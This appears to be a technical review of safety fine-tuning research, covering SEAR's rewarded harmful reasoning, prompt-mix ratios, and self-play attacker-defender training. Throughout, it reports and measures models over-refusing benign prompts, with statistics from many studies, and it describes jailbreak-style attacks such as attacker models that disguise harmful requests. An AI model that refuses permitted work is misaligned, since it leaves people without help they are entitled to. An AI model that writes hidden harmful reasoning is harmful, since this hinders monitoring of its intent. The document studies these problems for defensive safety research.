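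The comparison with TARS is less controlled. SEAR beat a TARS model more than four times its size, but the two used different training data and reward models. The answer-only baseline, which the researchers present as their reproduction of TARS, isn't quite the original recipe either. Only a tenth of the benign prompts in SEAR's training set were borderline prompts from OR-Bench, compared with half in TARS. Since Kim and colleagues found that borderline prompts improved the trade-off, the baseline might have scored higher with more of them.

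Results also varied widely between checkpoints, as the researchers expected from training with competing aims. To handle this, they trained each method four times and averaged the weights of those runs into one model per method. This treats the methods equally, but with only one score per method, readers can't tell how much the score would change with four new runs.

Another test started the model off with several sentences of harmful reasoning written by a different model and measured how safe the final answer was, on a scale from 0 to 1:

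| Harmful prompts from | SEAR | One score for both rewards | Answer reward only | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 0.901 | 0.894 | 0.869 | 0.610 |
| Fortress | 0.815 | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.677 |

Qwen3-32B scored only 0.752 and 0.659, so size alone does not give a model this ability to recover. But SEAR's lead over the single-score version is small, at 0.007 and 0.017. The judge was also the moderation classifier that supplied the safety reward during training. Unlike Qwen3, all three trained models had been rewarded for answers that this classifier rated highly, so the choice of judge may partly explain the large gap between them and Qwen3.

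The researchers had other models write examples in which harmful reasoning turns back towards a safe answer, then fine-tuned the same starting model on those examples. This imitation did not reproduce the behaviour, and the fine-tuned model had a worse trade-off than SEAR, especially under attack.

### The risk in rewarding harmful reasoning

One risk of SEAR is that the reasoning may contain harmful content that the final answer leaves out. All of the safety tests judged only the final answer, so they don't measure this. A company that hides its model's reasoning could perhaps accept the risk, provided the reasoning never leaks, but anyone who runs an open model can read everything it writes. Harmful reasoning would also make a model harder to monitor, because a system that checks the reasoning for signs of bad intent would find them on many prompts that the model goes on to refuse.

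The researchers acknowledge that the reasoning could be harmful and say that the work is for research only. They also capped the reward for harmful reasoning at 0.3. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the cap does little to weaken the push toward harmful reasoning while the rollouts' scores still differ. A group with half its reasoning scores at 0 and half at 0.3 gets advantages of −1 and +1, the same as with scores of 0 and 1. The cap removes any benefit from going beyond 0.3, so the push ends once every rollout reaches that score. Whether reasoning at that level is harmless enough to show to users depends on how well the scorer recognises dangerous detail.

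The attacks may also have favoured SEAR because, as in the TARS experiments, GCG targeted the start of the reasoning, and SEAR was trained specifically to recover from harmful reasoning. An attack on the point where the model turns back towards a safe answer would be a harder test, but would take more compute.

SEAR's reasoning stayed on topic. On WildJailbreak, a judge rated its relevance to the prompt at 0.866, compared with 0.832 for TARS and 0.865 for the original model, so SEAR did not simply learn to recite generic harmful text to collect the reward. But it also remains unclear whether the reasoning has to be harmful. The researchers report no run in which separate scores rewarded another kind of exploration, such as listing innocent reasons a person might have for asking, though they suggest that other kinds may reduce over-refusal more effectively. If one of them matched SEAR's results,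 developers could get the benefit of separate scores without training a model to write harmful reasoning.

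## How many harmful, benign and borderline prompts to use

Kim and colleagues found in their sweep that a larger share of harmful prompts makes a model safer but more likely to over-refuse, while borderline prompts improve the trade-off. Other researchers have studied the mix of prompts in more detail, mostly with supervised fine-tuning. Their results help explain why two developers can use the same ratio and get very different models.

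### A few per cent of safety examples

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned three open models on each mix. Each safety example paired a malicious instruction with a safe answer from GPT-3.5, usually a refusal. Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions the researchers checked by hand. With 500 to 1,000 safety examples (2.4% to 4.8% of the training set), its answers were much less harmful, and its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

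With 2,000 safety examples, or 9.1% of the training data, the model gave overcautious answers to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. The number of refusals may not have been the only cause, as Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set also had too few prompts like those in XSTest to teach the model that a question about killing weeds is harmless. The form of the harmful prompts mattered too. Models trained on harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on harmful instructions on the same topics.

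*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next generation of models, describes a similar experiment. As the researchers added safety data, the model's average helpfulness score stayed roughly level, but it wrongly refused more prompts. Even with all the safety data, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in the helpfulness test set. The rate was much higher on borderline prompts, where words such as "bomb" could trigger a refusal. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would have concluded that the extra safety data did almost no harm.

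Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) found that the right share of safety data depends on model size. In supervised fine-tuning, the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share than the 70-billion-parameter model to become comparably safe, and its rates of harmful answers and needless refusals were harder to balance. Meta also used a higher ratio of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas.

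Later studies have focused more on what the safety examples contain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares bare refusals with answers that give only the reason for not helping, again in supervised fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer 52% of the safe XSTest prompts after training with 256 bare refusals, and 84% after training with 2,048. With 256 to 1,024 reason-only answers, the rate stayed between 25% and 29%. Models of both types complied with at most 6% of the harmful test prompts. In this experiment, more safety data caused more over-refusal only when the answers were bare refusals.

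### What a single ratio leaves out

The effect of a prompt mix depends on at least four quantities: what share of the safety data each type of prompt makes up, how difficult the prompts are for the model, how closely the benign prompts resemble the harmful ones, and what share of the whole training run the safety data takes up. Researchers often describe a mix with only one number, such as 5% safety data or 50% harmful prompts.

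The figure of about 5% from Bianchi and colleagues doesn't conflict with the 50% in one of the TARS runs. The 5% is a share of the whole run, most of which taught the model to follow ordinary instructions, while the 50% is a share of a short safety stage for a model that could already follow instructions. If a developer puts 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign prompts into a run that also contains 198,000 math and programming problems, harmful prompts make up 50% of the safety data and 0.5% of the run.

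Two training sets with the same ratio of harmful to benign prompts can teach a model very different things, depending on how difficult the prompts are and how closely the benign ones resemble harmful ones. A model learns little from a harmful prompt that it already refuses every time. Questions about cooking rice and killing a Python process are both benign, but only the second gives the model practice in telling harmful-sounding wording from harmful intent.

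### Adding adversarial benign prompts one for one

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tested how training on harmful prompts affects a model, with and without benign prompts that resemble them. They used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained for safety.

The researchers took 5,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and had the model answer each one 64 times. Three safety classifiers voted on whether each answer was harmful, and the researchers used the share of harmful answers as the prompt's difficulty. The 8B model's answers were never harmful for 2,607 prompts and always harmful for five. The researchers discarded both groups, because the model had nothing left to learn from the first and had produced no safe answers to imitate for the second.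 For each of the remaining 2,388 prompts, they randomly picked one of the model's own safe answers as the training example.

Gupta and colleagues then trained one model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half. They repeated both runs with an equal number of adversarial benign prompts added, alternating harmful and benign. The benign prompts also came from WildJailbreak and were paired with answers in which the model had not refused. The harmful prompts, their order and their answers stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the added benign prompts.

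| Training prompts | 8B, attack success (%) | 8B, adversarial benign refused (%) | 8B, plain benign refused (%) | 3B, attack success (%) | 3B, adversarial benign refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 11.5 | 22.4 / 20.2 | 4.5 | 20.1 | 14.3 / 21.8 |
| Hardest harmful | 2.1 | 83.8 / 80.4 | 32.0 | 1.1 | 90.0 / 94.1 |
| Random harmful | 3.1 | 78.6 / 74.3 | 35.7 | 0.9 | 91.4 / 92.3 |
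| Hardest harmful and benign, 1:1 | 5.1 | 49.0 / 51.2 | 14.3 | 3.4 | 66.2 / 72.5 |
| Random harmful and benign, 1:1 | 7.9 | 30.0 / 39.8 | 16.7 | 6.8 | 52.4 / 54.5 |

Attack success is on WildJailbreak. The paired figures are refusal rates on two test sets of adversarial benign prompts, from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix.

After training on harmful prompts alone, the 8B model resisted nearly all attacks, but it refused 74–84% of the adversarial benign prompts and about a third of the plain ones. Adding an equal number of benign prompts lowered the refusal rate on adversarial benign prompts to 30–51%, but it raised attack success from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest prompts and from 3.1% to 7.9% with random ones. The smaller model followed the same pattern but still refused more.

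Gupta and colleagues describe the mixed runs as strictly better trade-offs. Neither type of run beats the other on both attack success and refusals of benign prompts, but the following comparison supports their view. Suppose a developer sent each prompt at random to either the original 8B model or the one trained on the hardest harmful prompts. Sending 68% of prompts to the trained model would match the 5.1% attack success of the corresponding mixed run, but the two models together would refuse 64% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, compared with 49% for the mixed run. By the same calculation, all four mixed runs refuse about 15 percentage points fewer of these prompts than random selection would at the same attack success. Adding the benign prompts therefore improved the trade-off curve as well as making the models less cautious.

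The safety results are weaker on other prompts. On WildGuardMix, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time against the 8B model trained on random harmful and benign prompts, compared with 3.2% against the original model. The researchers nevertheless state that scores on all three safety benchmarks remain well below the original model's.

The experiment also doesn't show that 1:1 is the best ratio, because it tested no other ratio. Adding the benign prompts to the harmful ones doubled the number of training prompts in each mixed run. The results are therefore most useful to a developer with a fixed set of harmful prompts, while the TARS sweep is more useful to one with a fixed training budget.

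The researchers argue that ordinary benign prompts would not have worked as well, because models rarely refuse them. They did not test this by mixing ordinary benign prompts with harmful ones. However, a control model they trained only on ordinary benign prompts refused 32.4% of WildJailbreak's adversarial benign prompts, compared with 22.4% for the original 8B model. That at least suggests that training on ordinary requests doesn't fix refusals of unusual ones.

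### Why resemblance matters

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation of how refusals spread from harmful prompts to benign ones. Since all prompts share the model's parameters, a small training step on prompt $x$ also affects another prompt $x'$. The effect grows with

$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^{\top}$$

where $z(x)$ is the list of scores that the model gives to every possible first token of its answer, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. $K$ is large when the same parameters affect the answers to both prompts. The researchers considered only the first token because it largely determines whether an answer will be a refusal.

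To measure $K$, they took 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmful-looking benign prompts and 25 ordinary ones, and summarised each matrix by a single number for its size. The similarity between the harmful and harmful-looking prompts was high and stayed about the same throughout supervised fine-tuning. Refusals of the two types rose together. In one run on Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about hurricanes temporarily reached about 10%.

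As an invented example, suppose every training example pushes equally hard, and a borderline prompt has a similarity of 0.6 to harmful prompts, 0.9 to other borderline prompts and 0.2 to ordinary benign ones. A hundred refusals of harmful prompts then push the model towards refusing the borderline prompt with a total strength of 60. Cancelling this push would take 67 borderline examples or 300 ordinary ones. The number of benign prompts a developer needs therefore depends on how closely they resemble the harmful ones. Real examples don't all push equally hard, since the push weakens once the model has learnt an answer, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

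Lu and colleagues propose reducing the similarity itself by adding a contrastive stage before safety training. In this stage, the model learns to make its internal representations similar for prompts of the same type and dissimilar for prompts of different types. They applied it at a middle layer, with the later layers frozen, using 250 harmful-looking prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts. They then fine-tuned the model much as Bianchi and colleagues had done, on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. For comparison, they also trained models without the contrastive stage, once with the standard mix and once with the XSTest prompts added to it.

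| | Standard mix | XSTest prompts added | Contrastive stage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | 72 | 69 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, safe answers to harmful prompts (%) | 72 | 77 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | 34 | 53 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, safe answers to harmful prompts (%) | 95 | 95 | 94 |
| Llama 3 8B, OR-Bench prompts answered (%) | 59 | 59 | 85 |
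| Llama 3 8B, safe answers to harmful prompts (%) | 93 | 91 | 91 |

The contrastive stage clearly helped all three models on OR-Bench, which supplied none of the training prompts, and lowered safety by at most two points. But it reduced some other abilities. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%, and for both larger models, a judge model slightly preferred the standard version's answers.

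This comparison puts the simpler remedy at a disadvantage, because the 250 added prompts made up only 1.2% of that training set, while the contrastive stage used balanced numbers of the two types of prompt. Adding a few thousand borderline prompts might have closed much of the gap without a separate stage. Still, the experiment shows that the same borderline prompts can produce quite different results depending on how a developer uses them.

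### Pairs on either side of the boundary

A developer can write benign and harmful prompts in pairs to make them as similar as possible. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, did this for a model that should refuse to write political propaganda but still answer factual questions about politics. In one pair, the benign prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, and the harmful one asks for a text condemning its enforcement of that policy as malicious. The researchers acknowledge that where to draw this line is up to whoever deploys the model.

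They first trained Qwen3-8B only on about 40,000 refusals of political prompts. The share of harmful political prompts it refused rose from 9.47% to 84.75%. The refusals also spread far beyond politics. On three general benchmarks, unsafe answers fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but over-refusal on XSTest, which the rate of unsafe answers does not measure, rose from 2% to 74%.

López-Ávila and colleagues then tried several types of benign training data. They trained the model to imitate refusals on harmful prompts and penalized KL divergence from the original model on benign ones.

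Training on about 5,000 general benign prompts mainly reduced over-refusal outside politics. Qwen3-8B over-refused 15.2% of XSTest prompts when the benign prompts were paired with answers from another dataset, and 5.2% when they were paired with answers it had written itself and a classifier had checked. With a second version of the refusal data, switching to its own checked answers lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%. Unsafe answers rose modestly.

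A further 11,955 benign prompts contained dangerous-sounding words or topics, such as violent figures of speech or dangerous verbs applied to harmless objects. They also reduced over-refusal on XSTest, although at least five of their 18 types match XSTest categories, so the test resembles the training data. According to the paper's main text, these prompts reduced unsafe answers, but according to a figure caption, they increased them from near zero. The caption seems more likely to be correct, because the model trained only on refusals already gave almost no unsafe answers.

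The benign halves of the pairs helped most on prompts near the political boundary. Adding just under 5,000 of them to more than 32,000 refusals lowered the refusal rate for benign prompts in 1,539 held-out pairs from 32.94% to 4.16%. The refusal rate for the harmful prompts in those pairs also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model answered about 443 more benign prompts and failed to refuse 64 more harmful ones. Many developers would accept that tradeoff for political persuasion, but perhaps not for prompts about weapons.

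The pairs did little to reduce over-refusal on other kinds of prompts. In a later comparison, where the training mix already included general benign prompts, adding the benign halves of the pairs lowered over-refusal on the held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left it at 13.2% on XSTest. For a DeepSeek model, over-refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the pairs and rose slightly on XSTest. Training runs with different random seeds could differ by up to 8 points on XSTest and 6.5 points on the pairs, so the effect on the pairs is much too large to be chance, but some of the smaller differences on XSTest may be due to chance. A developer who wants a precise boundary in several areas would probably need pairs for each area, plus more general benign prompts for everything else.

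### Choosing the harmful prompts

When Gupta and colleagues trained models on both harmful and benign prompts, using the hardest half of the harmful pool instead of a random half lowered attack success by 2.8 points on the 8B model and 3.4 points on the 3B model. But it also raised the refusal rate on adversarial benign prompts by 11 to 19 points. Both selections beat the random routing described above by about the same margin, so choosing harder prompts seems to have made the models more cautious without improving the trade-off between resisting attacks and answering benign prompts. The researchers suggest that the random half, which contained more easy prompts, taught the models to make finer distinctions.

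A developer who doesn't check which prompts were lost in filtering can also end up with fewer and easier harmful prompts than planned. López-Ávila and colleagues collected refusals much as Lee and colleagues had for ThinkSafe, and discarded any answer that wasn't a refusal. With one attempt per prompt, this left 8,009 prompts, or 19.88% of the pool, without a training example. These were probably among the prompts that most needed one. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the number to 79, though the researchers do not claim that the recovered prompts made the final model better.

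Another option is to choose prompts whose internal activations in the model differ as much as possible. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, collected 1,494 adversarial prompts from 32 papers on jailbreaks and recorded the activations each produced in Mistral 7B. Prompts from different families of attack often produced similar activations, so a set that looks varied to a human reader may contain many near-duplicates. The researchers therefore picked prompts one at a time, always taking the one whose activations were furthest from those of every prompt already chosen.

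With 100 adversarial prompts chosen this way, the fine-tuned model refused 498 of 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 461 after training on 100 random ones. The method also produced more refusals than random selection at every training set size from 50 to 100 prompts, and on a second test set. But going from 50 to 60 random prompts had a much larger effect, raising refusals from 125 to 376. Kang and colleagues counted only refusals of harmful prompts in this experiment, so the selected prompts may have just made the model more cautious, as the hardest prompts did for Gupta and colleagues.

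### What may change under reinforcement learning

Gupta, López-Ávila, Lu, Bianchi and their colleagues trained models to imitate fixed answers, as did *Refuse without Refusal* and the Llama 3 experiment on model size. Their prompt ratios may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where prompts affect the model differently.

In GRPO, a prompt contributes to training only if its rollouts earn different rewards, whereas in supervised fine-tuning every example contributes. In the difficulty scores from Gupta and colleagues, over half of the 5,000 adversarial prompts never drew a harmful answer from the 8B model in 64 attempts. The distribution they report for the rest suggests that only about a quarter of the 5,000 would give a group with mixed rewards if the model sampled eight answers per prompt and the judge scored each as simply safe or unsafe. If half of a batch consisted of adversarial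 prompts like these and nearly all the benign prompts gave varied helpfulness scores, the adversarial prompts would supply only about a fifth of the groups that contribute to training.

The uniform groups would also differ from the all-unsafe ones that Chen and colleagues describe. Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed every time on only five of 5,000 prompts, so almost all of its uniform groups would contain only safe responses. For a model like this, choosing harder prompts should save computation without changing the algorithm.

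Bare refusals caused much of the over-refusal in *Refuse without Refusal*, but this effect is less likely to carry over to reinforcement learning, where the policy writes its own answers and the reward determines whether a bare refusal does better than an explanation. Reinforcement learning also makes over-refusal easier to correct directly. When the policy refuses a benign prompt in some rollouts, a helpfulness reward makes those refusals less likely, whereas imitation only makes one particular helpful answer more likely. Fewer benign prompts may therefore be enough, though none of these studies tested this.

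Resemblance between prompts is probably important here too, since a model uses the same parameters for every prompt under any training method. Kim and colleagues' GRPO results with borderline prompts also suggest this.

### Attackers that train alongside the model

A fixed set of prompts becomes easier as reinforcement learning improves the policy. Harmful prompts that the policy at first sometimes refused and sometimes answered become prompts that it always refuses, so their effective share of the training shrinks. One way to address this is to train an attacker that keeps writing new prompts.

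*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind, Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a seed prompt that is either harmful or benign. It should turn a harmful seed into a disguised request with the same intent, and a benign seed into a prompt that looks harmful but isn't. The defender sees only the rewritten prompt and answers it. Both reason privately before they write, and classifiers then judge the prompt and the answer.

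The defender gains a reward for a safe answer and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It gains a second reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses that amount for the opposite. If both rewards are 1, refusing a harmful prompt earns +2 and giving a harmful answer to it earns −2. On a benign prompt, a safe answer earns +2 and a refusal earns 0. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, so the attacker can also win by provoking a refusal of a benign prompt. Without benign seeds, the defender could win every round by refusing everything.

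The attacker also gets a reward if a classifier gives its rewritten prompt the same label, harmful or benign, as the seed. This keeps the harmful share from drifting during training, as it would if the attacker could turn harmful seeds into benign prompts whenever that increased its reward. Self-play therefore still needs a mixing ratio, which the developer sets through the seeds.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game:

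$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_A,y_D)\big]$$

The attacker $\pi_A$ writes a prompt $y_A$, the defender $\pi_D$ writes an answer $y_D$, and $r$ is a score between −1 and 1 that is negative for unsafe answers. The theorem assumes that a plain refusal always scores 0, so the defender can guarantee an average of 0 by always refusing. The defender's average must then be at least 0 at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would do better by always using that prompt, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

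The guarantee covers only what the reward model classifies as unsafe, and real training may not reach an equilibrium, as the researchers point out. A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the theorem's conclusion, because a score of 0 counts as safe. The benign seeds and the second reward protect against over-refusal, but neither is part of the simplified game.

The experimental results are better evidence. The researchers trained five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using a relative of PPO that needs no value model. Across 14 safety benchmarks, these models resisted attacks better than models trained only as defenders on a fixed set of attacks. For models that already had safety training, attack success fell by 95% in the best case. Training the attacker and defender together also made the attacks 17.8% more varied, as measured by similarity in meaning. An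 attacker trained against a fixed defender gradually settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the seed.

The researchers found that training on the game's reward alone gave safe models that rarely over-refused but sometimes wrote worse answers in open-ended conversation. To prevent this, they optionally added supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers to ordinary prompts. These prompts are unrelated to refusals, so adding them reduces safety training's share of the whole run.

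Paulus and colleagues developed a related method, AdvGame, at about the same time. It also treats safety training as a game between an attacker and a defender. *GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play on a larger scale, starting from strong reasoning models, and reports that it made defenders more robust on held-out tests. Attackers from late in training were generally good at attacking earlier defenders, while early attackers were poor. A developer who trains against a saved attacker, or a saved list of its prompts, would therefore miss much of the benefit. In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacks lacked variety. Training the attacker against several defenders at once made the attacks more diverse.

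## Short answers and length penalties

If the reward measures only safety, a policy asked how to steal wallets gets as much reward for a blank reply, a one-line apology or an irrelevant fact about wallets as for a refusal that explains the problem and suggests something legal. The longer refusal is also more likely to lose reward, because each extra sentence is another one the judge might flag. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless sentence in a hundred, a one-sentence refusal would pass 99% of the time and a fifteen-sentence refusal 86% of the time.

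This pressure comes from the reward and would exist under any algorithm. The original version of GRPO adds to it.

### How GRPO's loss favours short refusals

The original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each answer first, so for a given advantage a long answer spreads the same total weight over more tokens than a short one. Take the group of eight answers from the first section, in which six safe answers have an advantage of +0.577 and two unsafe ones have −1.732. Each token of a 20-token refusal gets a weight of 0.577/20 = 0.029, and each token of a 400-token refusal gets 0.577/400 = 0.0014. A blank reply consists of a single token, the one that ends the answer, and that token gets the whole 0.577. (The objective also divides all these weights by eight, the group size.)

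The first few tokens matter most, because they largely determine whether an answer will be a refusal. The update reinforces the stock opening of the 20-token refusal, such as "Sorry", twenty times as strongly as the opening of the 400-token one. It discourages long harmful answers only weakly at each token. Each token of a 600-token harmful answer gets −0.0029, compared with −0.087 for each token of a 20-token one.

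In a reasoning model, the length includes the reasoning. A 20-token refusal after 1,000 tokens of reasoning gets about 0.0006 per token, a fiftieth of what it would get without reasoning. This may have contributed to the short outputs that Kim and colleagues saw when they trained TARS on harmful prompts alone, if their implementation used the original division. The bias stops once all eight answers are safe, since every advantage is then zero, but by then it may already have influenced the kind of refusal the policy writes.

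Two corrections give every token in a group with equal advantages the same weight. Write $m_{i,t}$ for the clipped term of token $t$ in answer $i$. The token-level loss, which DAPO uses, adds up the terms for the whole group and divides once by the total number of tokens:

$$J_{\text{token}}=\frac{1}{T_1+\dots+T_G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} m_{i,t}$$

Dr. GRPO, a variant from 2025, replaces each answer's own length with a constant $C$, such as the maximum length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation:

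$$J_{\text{Dr}}=\frac{1}{G\,C}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} m_{i,t},\qquad \hat{A}_i=r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

Suppose three of the six refusals have 20 tokens, the other three have 400, and the two harmful answers have 600 each. Under the original loss, a token in a short refusal counts 20 times as much as one in a long refusal. Under either correction, tokens in short and long refusals count equally, and a token in a harmful answer counts three times as much in the opposite direction.

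Weighting every token equally tends to give harmful answers more influence than refusals in refusal training, because harmful answers often contain long instructions while refusals are short. In this group, the original loss gives the safe and unsafe answers equal total weight, whereas a token-level loss gives the two harmful answers about 74% of the total. Training then pushes the policy mainly away from harmful answers and less towards refusals, so it gives the policy less guidance on what to write instead.

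The printed formula does not always show which version a study used. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the original objective, which divides each answer's contribution by its length, but the paper's training settings list a token mean.

### Floors, costs and bands

Correcting the loss removes GRPO's preference for short refusals but gives the policy no reason to write longer ones. A developer who wants a particular length can add a term to the reward:

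- A floor reduces or removes the reward for any answer below a minimum length.
- A linear cost subtracts a fixed amount for every token.
- A band leaves answers near a reference length alone and subtracts more the further an answer falls outside the range.

Linear costs usually serve to stop answers from growing. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, used one while training Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with GRPO to answer questions about sound clips. A judge checked the model's reasoning against a list of criteria written for each question. Longer reasoning can satisfy more criteria, so the researchers expected the policy to pad its reasoning with repetition and invented details. To counter this, they added a weighted term

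$$R^{\text{over}}_i = 1-\frac{|o_i|}{L}$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in the reasoning and $L$ is a reference length. Yu and colleagues report that the reasoning settled at a stable length, avoiding both a collapse to very short reasoning and unlimited growth. Which way length drifts depends on the rest of the reward. A reward for the final answer alone gives the policy no reason to keep writing out its reasoning, whereas a reward for satisfied criteria gives it a reason to add more.

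A safety-only reward already favours short answers, so a linear cost would make matters worse. A band can work in both directions. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write the next message that a particular person would have written in a chat or a Reddit thread. A judge scored how easily the model's message could pass for the real one, and a length penalty applied to messages much shorter or longer than the real one. If $r$ is the length of the model's message divided by the length of the real one, and $[r_{\min}, r_{\max}]$ is the range without a penalty, the penalty is

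$$p=\min(p_{\max},\ a\,u+b\,v)$$

$$u=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{r}{r_{\min}}\right),\qquad v=\max\left(0,\ \frac{r}{r_{\max}}-1\right)$$

Here $u$ is how far the message falls short of the range, $v$ is how far it exceeds the range, $a$ and $b$ are the weights on $u$ and $v$, and $p_{\max}$ caps the penalty.

For chat, the range was 0.6 to 1.4, the weights were 0.40 for shortness and 0.20 for excess length, and the cap was 0.40. Suppose the real message has 200 tokens and the model writes 10. Then $r$ = 10/200 = 0.05, $u$ = 1 − 0.05/0.6 = 0.917, and the penalty is 0.40 × 0.917 = 0.367. This is heavy, since the judge's part of the reward could not exceed 0.667. The penalty for a message of 400 tokens, twice the real length, would be only 0.086, and it would not reach the 0.40 cap until 840 tokens.

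The cap can make the penalty constant for very short outputs. For Reddit, the researchers used a range of 0.8 to 1.1, a weight of 0.45 for shortness and a cap of 0.25. Any comment below about 36% of the real length loses the same 0.25, so the penalty doesn't favor a comment at 30% of the real length over a blank one.

To see how these terms would affect rewards for refusals, suppose the policy writes five replies to the wallet question, all with a safety score of 1. The lengths are invented. The floor sets the reward to 0 below 50 tokens, the linear penalty is 0.0001 per token, and the band uses the chat settings with a reference length of 150.

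| Reply | Tokens | Safety alone | Floor | Linear cost | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.60 |
| Remark about leather | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.64 |
| Bare apology | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.69 |
| Apology padded with empty sentences | 150 | 1 | 1 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Explanation with legal alternatives | 150 | 1 | 1 | 0.985 | 1 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and here the rewards differ only in the linear length penalty. The blank reply therefore gets an advantage of +0.94 and the explanation −1.22, even though the penalty is small. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages. A length penalty that has little effect while the group contains harmful answers can therefore determine the advantages once the policy refuses every time. The band avoids this problem for answers inside the range because it penalizes none of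 them.

The floor and the band both favour the longer refusals, but neither distinguishes the explanation from the padded apology. Both also require choosing a suitable length. Wang and colleagues could use the length of a real person's message, but a refusal has no natural reference length. A safe example answer, such as those that Beacon trains on, could supply one, but two sentences may be plenty for a request for hate speech and too few for someone who asks about overdoses.

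Neither study trained a model to refuse, and the main comparisons in Wang and colleagues' experiments vary the judge's score, not the band. We can therefore only infer from other tasks how these terms would affect refusals. There is more direct evidence on whether longer refusals are better.

### Padded refusals and one-sentence reasons

In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety judge gives better scores to longer refusals. They paired the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench with either a terse refusal or one padded with filler. The judge gave both kinds the best possible score.

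They found much the same with real answers. They had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three kinds of safe answer, and the resulting models refused 998 times in total. The model trained on fixed refusal phrases averaged 17 words per refusal, and the one trained on explanations written for each request averaged 71. Both had an average harm score of 1.09, on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. Across all 998 refusals, longer ones scored slightly worse, with a correlation of 0.21.

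These results concern the judge, not what a policy would learn from it, but they suggest how a length floor could fail. A safety judge neither rewards nor penalises padding in refusals, so once a floor penalises short ones, a stock apology followed by a few empty sentences earns the full reward.

Longer training answers don't necessarily reduce over-refusal either. *Refuse without Refusal* compared bare refusals with answers that give only the reason for not helping. The reasons were about four times as long as the bare refusals, so the researchers controlled for length by also training models on just the first sentence of each reason. The table gives over-refusal on XSTest after supervised fine-tuning with 256 safety examples. The strict judge also counted partial refusals and answers that offered only off-target cautions.

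| Training answer | Average characters | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Gemma 2 9B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 89 | 52 | 44 | 50 | 69 |
| First sentence of the reason | 98 | 26 | 30 | 31 | 31 |
| Whole reason | 361 | 29 | 25 | 32 | 35 |
| Refusal followed by reason | 457 | 61 | 51 | 56 | 63 |

Training on one-sentence reasons reduced over-refusal by 14 to 38 percentage points, even though these answers are hardly longer than bare refusals. Training on the longest answers, which refused and then explained why, caused the most over-refusal in three of the four models. Models trained on one-sentence reasons complied with at most 5% of the harmful test prompts, so the improvement did not come from answering everything.

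The opening of an answer seems to affect over-refusal more than its length does. Moving the refusal phrase from the beginning of the full answer to the end, with nearly the same words, lowered Llama's over-refusal from 61% to 40%. Even a harmless fixed opening, "Thank you for asking!", raised over-refusal from 29% to 56% when it was put before every reason, presumably because the model had learnt to associate it with not helping. Varying the wording of the refusal phrase reduced the problem but did not remove it.

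GRPO's original loss divides by response length, which gives extra weight to the openings of short refusals. This may be the strongest reason to correct the division, because stock openings increased over-refusal in supervised training. The same effect is less certain in reinforcement learning, where the policy also answers benign prompts and can lose reward for opening those answers with a refusal.

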